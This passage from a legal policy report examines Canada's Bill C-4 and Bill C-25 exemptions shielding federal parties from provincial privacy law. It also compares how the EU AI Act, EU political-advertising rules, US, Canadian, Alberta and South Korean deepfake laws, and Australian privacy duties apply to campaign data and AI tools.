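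The parties' last constitutional argument was interjurisdictional immunity, which protects the core of a federal power from serious interference by provincial law, even where no federal law conflicts with the provincial one. They relied on a 1965 decision that a municipal by-law could not stop residents from displaying signs in a federal election. Justice Weatherill held that banning political activity was different from requiring parties to answer questions about it. The closer comparison was a 2014 ruling that Quebec could make banks disclose their currency conversion charges, even though banking is a federal matter. The parties had warned that opponents could overwhelm a campaign with requests, but the judge thought the burden would be minimal.

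The remaining issue was the 2023 amendment. Weatherill accepted that Parliament may declare what its earlier laws mean, and that such a declaration applies to cases still before the courts. But section 385.2 described only the purpose of "this section", which had taken effect more than a year after Loukidelis's ruling. The judge noted that Parliament could easily have added words to make it retroactive. Weatherill did not decide whether the section was constitutional.

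All three parties appealed in June 2024, asking the Court of Appeal to overturn the whole order and declare that the provincial commissioner had no jurisdiction over them, according to The Hill Times' *Federal parties appeal court order to follow stricter voter data rules*. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association urged them to drop the litigation and work on a national privacy regime instead.

### Part 4 of Bill C-4, clause by clause

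The government introduced Bill C-4 on 5 June 2025 as a package to make life more affordable. Part 3 repeals the federal fuel charge, but Part 4, on party privacy, has nothing to do with the cost of living. The final text, the Government of Canada's *Making Life More Affordable for Canadians Act* (2026), adds sections 446.1 to 446.7 to the Canada Elections Act.

Section 446.1 defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual". The next clause of the bill repeals it, apparently because an identical definition elsewhere applies from 2026 and this one is needed only for the period before then.

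Section 446.2 repeats the 2023 phrase about a "national, uniform, exclusive and complete regime", but applies that purpose to all the provisions on personal information in the Canada Elections Act. The 2023 wording covered only "this section", the phrase Weatherill had relied on.

Section 446.3 lets a party carry out "any activities in relation to personal information" in accordance with its policy. The activities must serve its participation in public affairs by endorsing candidates and supporting their election. Other federal laws still apply.

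Section 446.4 bars provinces and territories from requiring a party that takes part in public affairs in this way to comply with a privacy law, unless the party's own policy provides otherwise. The exemption also covers candidates, local associations, employees, volunteers and anyone else acting on the party's behalf. Under a second subsection, nobody can require them to give people access to their personal information or details about it, to correct it, or even to receive requests for correction. The three residents had asked for access and for details of how the parties had used and shared their data.

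Sitting MPs are not on the list. A provincial adjudicator held in 2007 that PIPA did not apply to the constituency offices of federal MPs, but Loukidelis disagreed with that reasoning in 2022, and Weatherill thought Loukidelis had dealt with it correctly. The shield clearly covers an MP who campaigns for the party. It is less obvious whether it also covers a file on a constituent's immigration problem.

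Section 446.5 requires parties, and everyone acting for them, to follow the party's privacy policy. Breaking the policy is a violation that can bring a financial penalty, and the privacy officer must certify each year that the party complies. The 2018 scheme had no penalty for a party that ignored its policy.

Section 446.6 requires the policy to be public, in plain language and in both official languages. The policy must also cover the privacy officer, types of information, examples and staff training described earlier. Unlike the 2018 list, the new one did not require a party to say how it protected its data or when it might sell it.

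Section 446.7 requires the Chief Electoral Officer to hold at least one meeting a year about how the parties protect personal information, but Part 4 did not require any party to attend.

The final clause of Part 4 backdates sections 446.1 to 446.4 to 31 May 2000, the day the Canada Elections Act received royal assent. Another clause treats the 2023 section as if it had never come into force. PIPA dates from 2004, so legally it has never governed the federal parties' campaign work. The backdating does not cover section 446.5, so the parties' immunity covers nearly 26 years in which they had no statutory duty to follow their own policies.

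### Six hours of hearings and a sunset clause

The Senate sent Part 4 to its Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs for study but did not give the committee power to amend it. The committee heard witnesses for six hours over three meetings on 12 February 2026. The committee's fullest account is *Privacy Issues Regarding Federal Political Parties under the Canada Elections Act*, published in May 2026.

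Officials from the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, described Part 4 as a clarification, saying the Canada Elections Act alone had always governed the parties. Tamir Israel of the CCLA told senators that Canadians were losing provincial rights, including retroactively, and getting nothing meaningful at the federal level. The 2024 judgment supports Israel's reading, since the court found that the provincial rights existed.

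Counsel for the parties defended a single national set of rules as easier for volunteers to follow. Caroline Simard, the Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces the Act, pointed out that "every party has its own unique policy". Her office would have to become expert in 15 of them, many vaguely worded and often changed. So each party can follow one policy across the country, but different parties can treat the same voter quite differently.

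Counsel also testified that the parties' policies allow for correction but do not expressly give people a right of access. Perrault noted that people can hardly correct a record they have not seen.

On 18 February the committee reported that it shared the government's aim of a uniform national regime, but a majority had serious concerns about the proposed one. The majority recommended removing Part 4, splitting it from the bill or giving it an expiry date. In its May report the majority called the rules "gravely inadequate".

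On the Senate floor, senators then defeated a motion to delete Part 4 and another to write minimum safeguards into it. They adopted a sunset clause, under which the provisions on exclusive federal jurisdiction would lapse three years after royal assent. The clause would have kept those provisions in place until then and put pressure on the government to replace them with something stronger. The Senate passed the amended bill on 26 February.

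The Commons rejected the amendment on 12 March. In its motion, the government argued that Parliament should decide how federal parties communicate with Canadians, and promised more privacy provisions in the same session. It also cited a tradition that senators defer to the Commons on election law, particularly where all recognised parties in the House agree. That agreement was a weak reason for deference, because the parties were agreeing to exempt themselves.

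Geist's *Government Enacts Political Party Anti-Privacy Rules With Bill C-4 Royal Assent Sprint* reports that Elizabeth May of the Green Party was the only MP to speak. The motion carried without a recorded vote. The Senate withdrew its amendment, and the bill received royal assent within hours. Nine days earlier, Steven MacKinnon, the government's leader in the House and a former national director of the Liberal Party, had said that the Liberals "essentially comply with PIPEDA". Under section 446.4, voters cannot require the party to show them the records that would confirm this.

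### What Bill C-25 added

The promised provisions came in Bill C-25, which received royal assent on 18 June 2026. The Government of Canada (2026) presented the bill mainly as a defence against threats such as foreign interference. The bill largely revives the privacy measures of Bill C-65. The final text, the Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), adds to what each party's policy must contain. Section 446.5 makes the policy binding, so a party that breaks one of the new terms commits a violation.

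| Subject | Bill C-76 (2018) | Bill C-4 (March 2026) | Bill C-25 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Policy must describe it | Not on the list | Policy must require safeguards that match the sensitivity of the data |
| Data breaches | Nothing | Nothing | Policy must require the party to tell people at real risk of significant harm |
| Sale of data | Policy must explain when it may happen | Not on the list | Policy must prohibit it |
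| Breaking the policy | No penalty | Penalty | Higher penalty |
| Access and correction | No right | No one can require it | No one can require it |

The breach rule covers lost data as well as unauthorised access and disclosure. A party must tell the people affected "as soon as feasible" if there is a risk of significant harm, which includes humiliation, identity theft and damage to relationships. To judge the risk, the party considers how sensitive the information is and how likely someone is to misuse it.

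The party makes that judgment itself, and the Act does not require it to report the breach to any authority. Philippe Dufresne, the federal Privacy Commissioner, had asked that parties report breaches to an independent body as well as to the people affected. The recommendations reproduced on FIPA's background page on Bill C-4 set a limit of seven calendar days for reporting. Without a report to an independent body, a party that wrongly decides a leak is harmless may never have to explain the decision.

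Under the final text, the ban on sale does not stop a party from passing its data to another organisation without asking voters, provided that the recipient protects the data equally well. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had asked Parliament to restore C-65's restrictions on the sale and "non-consensual transfer" of personal information. The policy must also forbid the party from misleading people about why it collects their information, or publishing information "for the purpose of causing harm". That last ban would not cover careless publication, although such publication might breach the security rule.

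The maximum penalty rose from $1,500 to $25,000 for an individual and from $5,000 to $100,000 for an organisation. The individual maximum matters because volunteers must also follow the policy. The Commissioner of Canada Elections can now summon witnesses and demand documents when investigating violations, which makes it easier to enforce the duty to follow a policy.

Existing parties had three months, until mid-September 2026, to file a policy with the Chief Electoral Officer or face deregistration. A new party can register only if the Chief Electoral Officer is satisfied that its policy has the required contents. The policy must require the privacy officer or a delegate to attend the annual meeting, which is no longer optional.

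These changes partly address Bennett's objection that the scheme sets no outside standard. Outside standards now cover security, breach notices and the sale of data, but not what data a party may collect, how long it may keep it or when it needs consent. Bill C-25 did not change section 446.4. A voter who suspects that a party has recorded their religion incorrectly has no better way to find out than before.

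### The appeal and Bill C-36

In May 2026, almost two years after the parties filed their notices, the British Columbia appeal was still undecided, and Bennett thought the case might go on to the Supreme Court of Canada. Bill C-4 has changed what the judges have to decide. Weatherill's reasoning depended on the Canada Elections Act having no express bar on provincial privacy law. Parliament has now added one and backdated it to before PIPA existed. The parties can argue that this settles the appeal in their favour even if Weatherill was right about the law in 2024.

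The complainants would then have to challenge the new provisions. They had raised two objections to the 2023 section, and Weatherill ruled on neither. One was that it intruded on provincial power over privacy. That argument looks difficult, since Weatherill accepted that Parliament has exclusive power over federal elections and federal parties, and Loukidelis thought Parliament could displace provincial rules if it did so clearly. Backdating alone is unlikely to invalidate the law either. In a 2005 case about tobacco companies, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the constitution does not generally forbid retroactive laws outside criminal matters.

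The other objection relies on section 3 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which guarantees the right to vote. Courts have read it as protecting meaningful participation in elections, and the Centre for Digital Rights and FIPA told senators that the new regime violates it. The complainants did not argue this point before Weatherill, so a court that took it up would have little earlier argument to draw on. Bennett expects the case to focus more on federalism and less on privacy as it moves to higher courts.

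Parliament can still put the parties under a general privacy law. Section 446.4 blocks only provincial and territorial acts, and section 446.3 makes the parties' freedom subject to other federal acts. Bill C-36, the federal privacy bill, would therefore bind the parties only if its scope included them. A law limited to commercial activity would leave the original gap open. A broader law that did not mention parties would invite another dispute, because the parties could cite the words "exclusive and complete" in section 446.2.

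## What AI rules ask of campaigns and office-holders

Few AI-specific laws exempt political parties. Laws of this kind mostly cover what voters see and hear, such as an advertisement, a phone call or a faked video. They rarely cover the voter database or the scores a party computes from it. Some lawmakers have instead put AI duties in a privacy statute, and a party exempt from that statute is also exempt from those duties.

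### The election entry in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal, but the organisation that supplies one (the provider) must assess and reduce its risks, document how it works, test its accuracy, make human oversight possible and register it in an EU database. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must follow the provider's instructions, have a competent person oversee it and keep its logs. A party that builds a tool for its own use is both provider and deployer. Breaking these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

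Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(b) covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It leaves out systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets two conditions for the entry to apply. The system must be intended to influence elections and "not merely be incidentally capable of it", and people must be directly exposed to its output. Raising or lowering turnout counts as influence, and the system doesn't have to be effective. The entry applies regardless of who uses the system, though the Commission expects the main users to be parties, candidates and campaign organisations.

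A provider can sometimes opt out of the high-risk class, for instance if the system only does a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished. It cannot opt out if the system profiles people.

The Commission also reads "influencing the outcome" to include stages of an election other than voting, such as redrawing constituency boundaries. That would matter to incumbents, who in some countries have a say in the boundaries. But voters see a map-drawing model's output only as the finished map, and the draft does not explain whether seeing that map meets the exposure condition.

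### Three campaign tools

A chatbot that canvasses voters is the clearest case of a high-risk system. The draft gives the example of one that simulates political dialogue to win support for a candidate or policy. A bot that only reminds a party's supporters to vote should also be high-risk, since its purpose is to raise turnout. It is less certain whether a bot that only asks people how they intend to vote and records the answers is high-risk, because voters hear its output but its purpose is to collect information. A party that uses somebody else's general-purpose chatbot to canvass still has the duties of a provider, because the Act treats the party as the provider of a high-risk system.

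A model that ranks doors to knock on probably falls outside the entry because voters meet a volunteer and never see the ranking. Its purpose is still to influence votes, since the party wants volunteers to spend their time on people they can win over. The draft excludes systems that manage volunteers, schedule rallies or choose topics to focus on. Door-ranking is not among these exclusions or the examples on the European Commission's web page, *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

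The draft counts AI that optimises the targeting and delivery of political advertisements as high-risk, although the voter sees only the advertisement and not the calculation behind it. A party that uses a persuasion score to decide who gets an online advertisement is therefore running a high-risk system, but a party that uses the same score to decide who gets a visit apparently is not. The distinction could blur if the party connects its tools, because the Commission would assess linked AI systems as a whole where their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A ranking model that passes names straight to a canvassing chatbot would therefore probably count as part of the chatbot.

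The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), a critique by a network of organisations that support democracy, recommends that the Commission go further and treat voter-data analysis as high-risk whenever its output feeds directly into attempts to influence voters. That would include door-ranking. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the Act, which excludes systems whose output people aren't directly exposed to, and guidelines cannot change the wording of a law.

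Under the draft, a system that drafts leaflets for staff is also outside the entry, provided that the party reviews the text and the system does not distribute it. The Commission reasons that such a system helps to prepare campaign material and is not "intended to influence the outcome of an election". This reasoning is strained when the tool writes political slogans. It is also hard to reconcile with another of the draft's examples, a tool that checks the tone of campaign texts written by people. The Commission thinks that tool could arguably fall within the entry and needs the opt-out to escape it, which puts software that polishes a person's slogan closer to being high-risk than software that writes the slogan.

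The exclusion depends on staff checking the system's output before it reaches voters. If the same system wrote a different letter to each voter and sent it unchecked, voters would be directly exposed to its output, and both conditions would probably apply.

### Start dates and the national security exclusion

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In July the European Union passed an amending law that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. France's presidential election in the spring of 2027 will therefore take place before these duties apply. The Commission's guidelines are due in final form by the end of 2026.

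A system already on the market before the new date has to meet the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The same applies to further copies of the same model. A canvassing chatbot launched in November 2027 could therefore be used in later elections without meeting those duties, as long as its design did not change significantly. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, so the loophole may be narrower in practice. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless of design changes, but parties are not normally public authorities.

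Some of the Act's other rules already bind campaigns. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to infer people's political opinions. Since August 2026 chatbots have had to make clear that they are machines, unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has had to disclose it. A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video, made or altered by AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Evident satire needs only a lighter form of disclosure. The Act also requires disclosure of AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, so a leaflet that party staff have checked would need no label.

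The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. This exclusion covers a government security service's use of AI to look for foreign interference in an election, but not a party's campaign tools. If the service lent the same system to a minister's campaign, the Act would apply to that use, because the system would no longer be used exclusively for national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. Only those in government have any say over how their own agencies distinguish the two.

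### Targeted advertising under Regulation 2024/900

The European Union has a separate law on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025. It is stricter about data than the AI Act, but its limits on targeting cover only online advertising.

Under Article 18, an advertiser may use personal data to target a political advertisement, or to decide who sees it, only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person gave separate, explicit consent to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, the advertiser may not use specially protected data, which includes political opinions, to profile people. It also may not target people it knows to be at least a year below voting age.

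These conditions rule out much of the method described earlier for building a voter's record. A party cannot target online advertisements using bought data or the electoral roll, because it did not collect either from the voter. A score that predicts which party somebody supports would also break the conditions, because it is a profile of their political opinions.

Article 18 does not apply to messages a party sends to its own members, former members and newsletter subscribers, provided the party relies on information those people gave it and does not use personal data to select among them. A party may send one newsletter to its whole list. If it picks out members who rent their homes and writes to them about rents, it loses the exception and must meet all the conditions of Article 18. Charities, foundations and other non-profit bodies have the same exception, so it is not a privilege for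 parties.

The advertiser must also disclose the groups it targeted, the types of data it used and whether AI chose the recipients. Journalists, researchers, campaign groups and political actors can request this information free of charge, so one party can find out how a rival targeted its advertisements. National data regulators enforce the targeting rules and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum. The European Data Protection Board, made up of those regulators, must write guidelines on the rules. It was still gathering views from interested groups in 2026 (EDPB, 2026).

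The European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), a consultation draft, applies the targeting rules to parties even when they run their own advertising. It also applies them to public authorities that target political advertisements online, although authorities that don't sell advertising services are exempt from the labelling duties.

Official public information from an authority, including from members of the government, is not political advertising, according to *Political advertising in the EU*, a summary by Alexandra Geese, a member of the European Parliament. The Regulation does not extend this exclusion to messages designed to influence an election. Still, a ministry that advertises a new benefit a month before polling day can argue that it is only informing people, which an opposition party cannot do because it has no ministry.

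Google and Meta responded to the Regulation by ending political advertising in the EU, which has probably done more to reduce targeting on their platforms than any fine. Parties can still post for free, and the platforms' algorithms decide who sees the posts. Door-to-door canvassing and printed letters remain subject to the GDPR but not to Article 18.

### United States: a decision not to regulate, and a rule on calls

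In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to confirm that deceptive deepfakes break an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation". In September 2024 the FEC declined to write new rules on AI and instead published an interpretation that the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

The ban applies only when a candidate, or someone working for one, falsely claims to speak for another candidate or party in a damaging way. A fake recording of an opponent might count if a court accepts that whoever made it was pretending to speak for the opponent. Apart from a separate rule on fraudulent fundraising, the ban doesn't cover independent groups, so here the law is stricter with candidates than with their outside supporters. The FEC also lost its quorum in May 2025, and it can't make rules or open enforcement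 cases without one.

In January 2024, some New Hampshire voters received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary. In February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies and broadcasters, ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The Act's consent rule for robocalls to mobile phones, which campaigns must also follow, therefore covers calls that use AI-generated voices.

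Campaigns may still make up to three artificial or prerecorded calls to a home landline in any 30 days without consent. The ruling covers only voices, so it does not apply to a chatbot that canvasses by text. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so a judge could disagree with it about AI voices. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, $6 million under a different law, which bans false caller identification. A state jury later acquitted Kramer of criminal charges.

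No federal rule covers the systems that choose whom to call.

### State deepfake laws and the courts

Texas and California passed the first laws on election deepfakes in 2019, and by the end of 2025 more than half of US states had one. Some ban deceptive fakes of candidates during a set period before an election, and others require a label. Texas makes it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. A candidate convicted under Minnesota's law can lose the nomination or the office.

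Most of these laws exempt satire, news reporting and fakes that carry a clear label. Many also protect broadcasters that are paid to run an advertisement, partly because federal law forbids stations to censor a candidate's advertisements, even those they recognise as deepfakes. The exceptions rarely mention parties, so a party that publishes an unlabelled fake of an opponent is generally as liable as anybody else.

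Courts have been the greater obstacle to these rules. In 2024 Christopher Kohls made a parody advertisement that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her campaign. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such videos should be illegal and signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down both. One required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, which conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The other banned the distribution of deceptive fakes. The judge held that it violated the First Amendment because it restricted speech based on its content, viewpoint and speaker when the state had less restrictive options.

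Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator. The federal appeals court refused to suspend the law, without deciding whether it was constitutional. The court found that the law did not threaten Kohls's videos, because he had labelled them as parody, and that Franson had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. Labelling requirements may survive legal challenges more easily than bans, though courts also examine compelled speech closely.

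Congress could override the state deepfake laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year bar on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and instructing officials to draft a federal law to replace them. The order listed some subjects that the draft should leave to the states, including child safety and the states' own use of AI, but did not list election deepfakes. The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the deepfake laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

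### Deepfake bans in Canada and South Korea

Bill C-25, the Canadian law that also revised the federal parties' privacy policies, bans sophisticated, deliberately misleading deepfakes of "electoral actors", according to the Government of Canada. It also extends protection against unlawful attempts to influence a vote from the campaign period to the whole year.

Alberta's deepfake ban, in Bill 23, sets different tests for creating a deepfake and distributing one. According to the Government of Alberta's *Justice Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* (2026), nobody may create a deepfake that would be likely to mislead voters if its creator published it. The government's fact sheet mentions no need to prove that the creator meant to mislead. Someone who distributes another person's deepfake breaks the law only if they intend to mislead voters. A campaign worker who shares a deepfake believing it is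 real should therefore not be breaking the law, but a colleague who made it as a joke might be.

Alberta protects party leaders, ministers, members of the legislature, candidates, people seeking a nomination or party leadership, and election officials. The list covers incumbents throughout their terms but challengers only once they enter a contest, so a fake that damages a likely opponent before then may be legal. It also leaves out other people a campaign might want to discredit, such as union leaders or journalists.

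Alberta's political parties may not fake an opponent's voice, but they are exempt from the province's privacy act, so they can compute a score for every voter without telling them.

South Korea's law is stricter. Since January 2024 it has barred everyone from campaigning with realistic AI-made audio, images or video in the 90 days before an election, even if the material is labelled. Violators face up to seven years in prison. The rule would now forbid the AI avatar that Yoon Suk-yeol's campaign used to answer voters' questions in the 2022 presidential election.

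### AI duties inside privacy statutes

From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require privacy policies to disclose certain automated decisions, according to a review by the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026). The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must describe the kinds of information and decisions involved.

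The disclosure duty does not apply to exempt parties, because it binds only bodies that the Act covers. Elected representatives and contractors are also exempt when they do political work. A department that uses software to decide who receives a benefit will have to disclose it, but the governing party will not have to disclose the software it uses to decide which voters to target.

Repealing the exemption might not change this. A party could argue that a decision to knock on one door and not another does not significantly affect anyone's rights or interests. The Act's examples are legal benefits, contractual rights and access to important services. The ICO suggested that political microtargeting might count as such a decision, but it was discussing the GDPR, and no Australian court has had reason to consider the question.

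The exposure draft of Australia's next privacy reforms would narrow the exemption for small businesses, but none of the changes that Johnson Winter Slattery lists would affect the political exemption. If the draft became law in that form, the gap between the privacy obligations of parties and those of other organisations would widen, because companies would face a new fairness test for everything they do with personal data.

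Several American states have also put AI duties into privacy law. Virginia's law lets people opt out of profiling that feeds into decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but it explicitly exempts political organisations. California's regulations on automated decisions, which companies must follow from January 2027, do not cover party committees either, and they concern decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit, not campaigning.

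### Named exemptions and rules that miss the database

Legislators can end a named exemption by repealing its clause. When a rule binds parties but covers only calls or fake videos, there is no exemption to repeal, and legislators would have to add new wording to extend it to voter databases.

| Rule | Binds parties? | Covers persuasion scores? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, point 8(b) | Yes, from December 2027 | If they steer online advertisements or a chatbot | Voters must be directly exposed to the output |
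| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Yes | If they target online advertisements | Targeting limits apply only online |
| US rule on AI-voiced calls | Yes | No | Covers calls, not the choice of whom to call |
| US state deepfake laws | Yes | No | Cover fake media; courts have struck some down |
| Canada's and Alberta's deepfake bans | Yes | No | Cover fakes of listed people |
| Australia's automated-decision duty | No | No | Named exemption; decision must also be significant |
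| Virginia's profiling opt-out | No | No | Named exemption; decision must also be significant |

Of the rules in the table, only Australia's and Virginia's exempt parties by name. Even without the exemption, the duty in both cases would cover only significant decisions.

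## The case for leaving parties outside privacy law

Parties have seldom had to defend their exemptions in detail. The fullest defence came on 12 February 2026, when senators questioned lawyers for three Canadian parties about Part 4 of Bill C-4 (Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs, *Evidence*, 2026). Alexis Levine represented the Liberals, Michael Wilson the Conservatives and Carmela Allevato the New Democrats. Australia's government made a shorter case in 2000. Many of these arguments are objections to a particular kind of law, such as a provincial one or one written for shops, more than to binding rules in general.

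### Parties have to talk to voters

Levine first argued that democracy needs parties to talk with voters and listen to their answers. A party that hears a complaint on the doorstep and returns two months later with a proposal must have kept a record of it. On this argument, parties need looser rules than companies because volunteers would have fewer of these conversations if they had to read out a consent statement first. Levine said such statements would limit "the democratic dialogue". Senator Donna Dasko replied, "You mean you would be limiting your data collection."

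Levine added that a public inquiry into foreign interference, led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue, had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Canadian democracy. On this view, direct conversation with voters is the best defence against misinformation.

Critics of the exemption accept much of this. Elizabeth Denham, a former privacy commissioner of both British Columbia and the United Kingdom, agreed that parties need data and that consent is hard to manage during elections, and suggested that the law could treat voters as having consented to reasonable collection. Philippe Dufresne, the federal Privacy Commissioner, told the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs that consent can be implied where people would reasonably expect the use, but that sensitive information calls for express consent. A voter who asks for a lawn sign expects the party to record their address,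 but probably not their religion.

The British Columbia judgment that the parties appealed would not have stopped these conversations either, because it let the parties keep collecting data without consent.

Parties also use their data to decide whom not to talk to. Sara Bannerman, a professor of communication policy, told the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs that campaigns save effort by skipping people whose votes they can already predict. She considered this contrary to the inclusive purpose of democracy.

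Parties' need to talk with voters justifies a special rule for canvassing, such as the one in British law. It is a much weaker justification for letting them buy or infer data, since that data doesn't come from talking with voters. It is no reason to excuse a party from keeping its files secure.

### Political speech has special protection

In 2000, Australia's attorney-general, Daryl Williams, defended the new exemption by telling Parliament that freedom of political communication was "vitally important to the democratic process" and that the exemption would encourage it. His argument assumes that privacy law would restrict political communication if it applied to parties.

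Canada's New Democrats made a similar claim in the British Columbia case. According to Bennett, they argued that applying the provincial act to federal parties would interfere with the Charter rights to vote and to free expression. The adjudicator did not decide the point.

The best support for exempting parties comes from American law. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors. The Court reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech. If the Constitution protects a drug company that uses data to choose its audience, it should protect a political party that does the same at least as strongly.

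However, the Court objected mainly that Vermont had singled out one purpose and one group of speakers while letting others use the same records. A privacy law that treats all organisations alike avoids this problem. Most duties in such a law also leave a party free to say what it likes, since they concern the security of its files, the accuracy of its records and voters' access to them. Limits on whom a party may contact come much closer to restricting speech, and lawmakers need a stronger justification for them.

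Australia's Parliament later wrote a narrower exemption into the Spam Act, which does not apply to the extent that it would infringe the implied freedom of political communication. A similar clause in the Privacy Act would protect political speech without exempting everything else a party does with data.

Voters' willingness to speak also matters, and Bannerman's survey research suggests that people who learn how much data political parties collect may become less willing to interact with them online.

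### One national rule

Canada's constitution gives Parliament power over federal elections. Levine argued that talking to voters is the core of an election, so a province that regulates what parties do with voters' answers is regulating a federal election. The practical argument was that volunteers could not be expected to follow up to 14 overlapping laws, and that voters should have the same rights wherever they live. Cathy Hawara, an official at the Privy Council Office, gave much the same reason for the government's bill. The constitutional argument failed in court in 2024, before Parliament changed the law.

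The figure of 14 includes the federal regime and one for each province and territory. But Levine acknowledged that British Columbia was the only province claiming its privacy law covered federal parties. Alberta's law exempts parties, and Quebec's 2021 reform covers provincial parties. Bill Hearn, counsel for the Centre for Digital Rights, argued that Quebec's civil code also gives people a right of access, so the parties may have faced two regimes. Levine expected more provinces to follow British Columbia.

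Even the bill's critics accepted the practical argument. Senator Paula Simons, who thought the bill set its standards far too low, agreed that federal elections could not have a patchwork of provincial rules. In the debate recorded in the Senate of Canada's *Making Life More Affordable for Canadians Bill* (2026), Senator David Arnot, the committee's chair, described Parliament's jurisdiction as settled but was concerned with how Parliament used it. In *Speech to the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs*, Harvey (2026), British Columbia's current privacy commissioner, accepted that provincial law would be unnecessary if federal law gave voters a minimum level of protection.

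The argument is therefore good against provincial regulation but not against a federal privacy law. Britain has a single national regime that binds parties, and Levine endorsed that feature. The argument gives little support to letting parties write their own rules, because a voter's rights then vary from party to party.

### Volunteers and legal risk

Volunteers do most of the work in Canadian campaigns, which span 343 electoral districts. The parties argued that complicated legal duties discourage volunteers, so privacy law would leave campaigns short of people and reduce their contact with voters. Levine said that some volunteers already refuse senior roles because election law is so complex, and that the Commissioner of Canada Elections had issued 92 financial penalties in the previous year. Wilson contrasted the unpaid financial officer of a local association with the highly paid financial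 officer of a listed company.

British Columbia has tested this claim, as its privacy act has covered provincial parties since 2004. Tamir Israel of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association pointed out that they campaign under it. The act also covers small community groups. Harvey told senators that Bill C-4 would leave people with weaker rights against a federal party than against "their kid's swim team", a kind of club that volunteers often run.

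None of the parties' lawyers offered evidence that provincial parties had lost any volunteers because of the act. There is no obvious effect in Britain either, where Reform UK's membership passed 200,000 in 2025 although the party must comply with data protection law. This is a crude test, because many members never canvass, and the party might have attracted more helpers under looser rules.

The law can also place the risk on the party instead of the volunteer. British Columbia's act puts its duties on the organisation and fines individuals only for misconduct such as deception or obstructing the commissioner. Under the federal scheme, which the parties prefer, a volunteer who breaks the party's policy can face a personal penalty, so volunteers face more legal risk in this respect.

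The case for exemption is stronger for small parties. Stéphane Perrault, the Chief Electoral Officer, said they often ask Elections Canada for help meeting even the existing privacy policy requirements. A full set of duties would take up a larger share of their time than of a large party's. Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia suggested scaling penalties to a party's membership or finances, though this would not reduce the paperwork.

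### Access requests as a weapon

Levine did not have "any substantive disagreement" with letting voters see their files, but worried that a rival could organise hundreds of requests to tie up the people who should be contacting voters. Anyone can make a request, each one takes staff time to answer, and a campaign lasts only a few weeks.

The deadlines make it harder to disrupt a campaign with access requests. British Columbia gives an organisation 30 business days, or about six weeks, to reply to a request. Canada's 2025 federal campaign lasted about five weeks, so the reply to a request sent after the election was called would not have been due until after polling day. The provincial commissioner can also let an organisation ignore requests that are frivolous, or so repetitive or systematic that they would unreasonably interfere with its work.

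The closest real case to Levine's scenario is the wave of data requests that Reform UK received during Britain's 2024 election, so the fear of organised requests is realistic. British law lets an organisation refuse an excessive request, but that helps little when many people each ask once. However, Reform UK won about four million votes in July and did not reply to the requests until October. The requests led to a lawsuit, but only after the campaign.

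Perrault said he had heard nothing to suggest that British parties were struggling with the law, and that election officials tend to hear when something goes wrong. He also knew of no good reason to deny voters access to their records. Jason Woywada of FIPA, who managed a voter file in Manitoba for a decade, said that inaccurate records waste a lot of effort. Voters who correct their own records therefore save the party work.

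The risk of swamping could justify longer deadlines during a campaign. It doesn't justify refusing access for the years between elections.

### A regulator chosen by the government

A data regulator can demand documents, publish damaging findings and impose fines. An opposition party's files reveal its strategy, including the districts and voters it considers winnable. If the government chooses the regulator, it might choose someone who will investigate its opponents harder than its own party, or publish findings shortly before an election. On this argument, such a regulator should have no power over parties.

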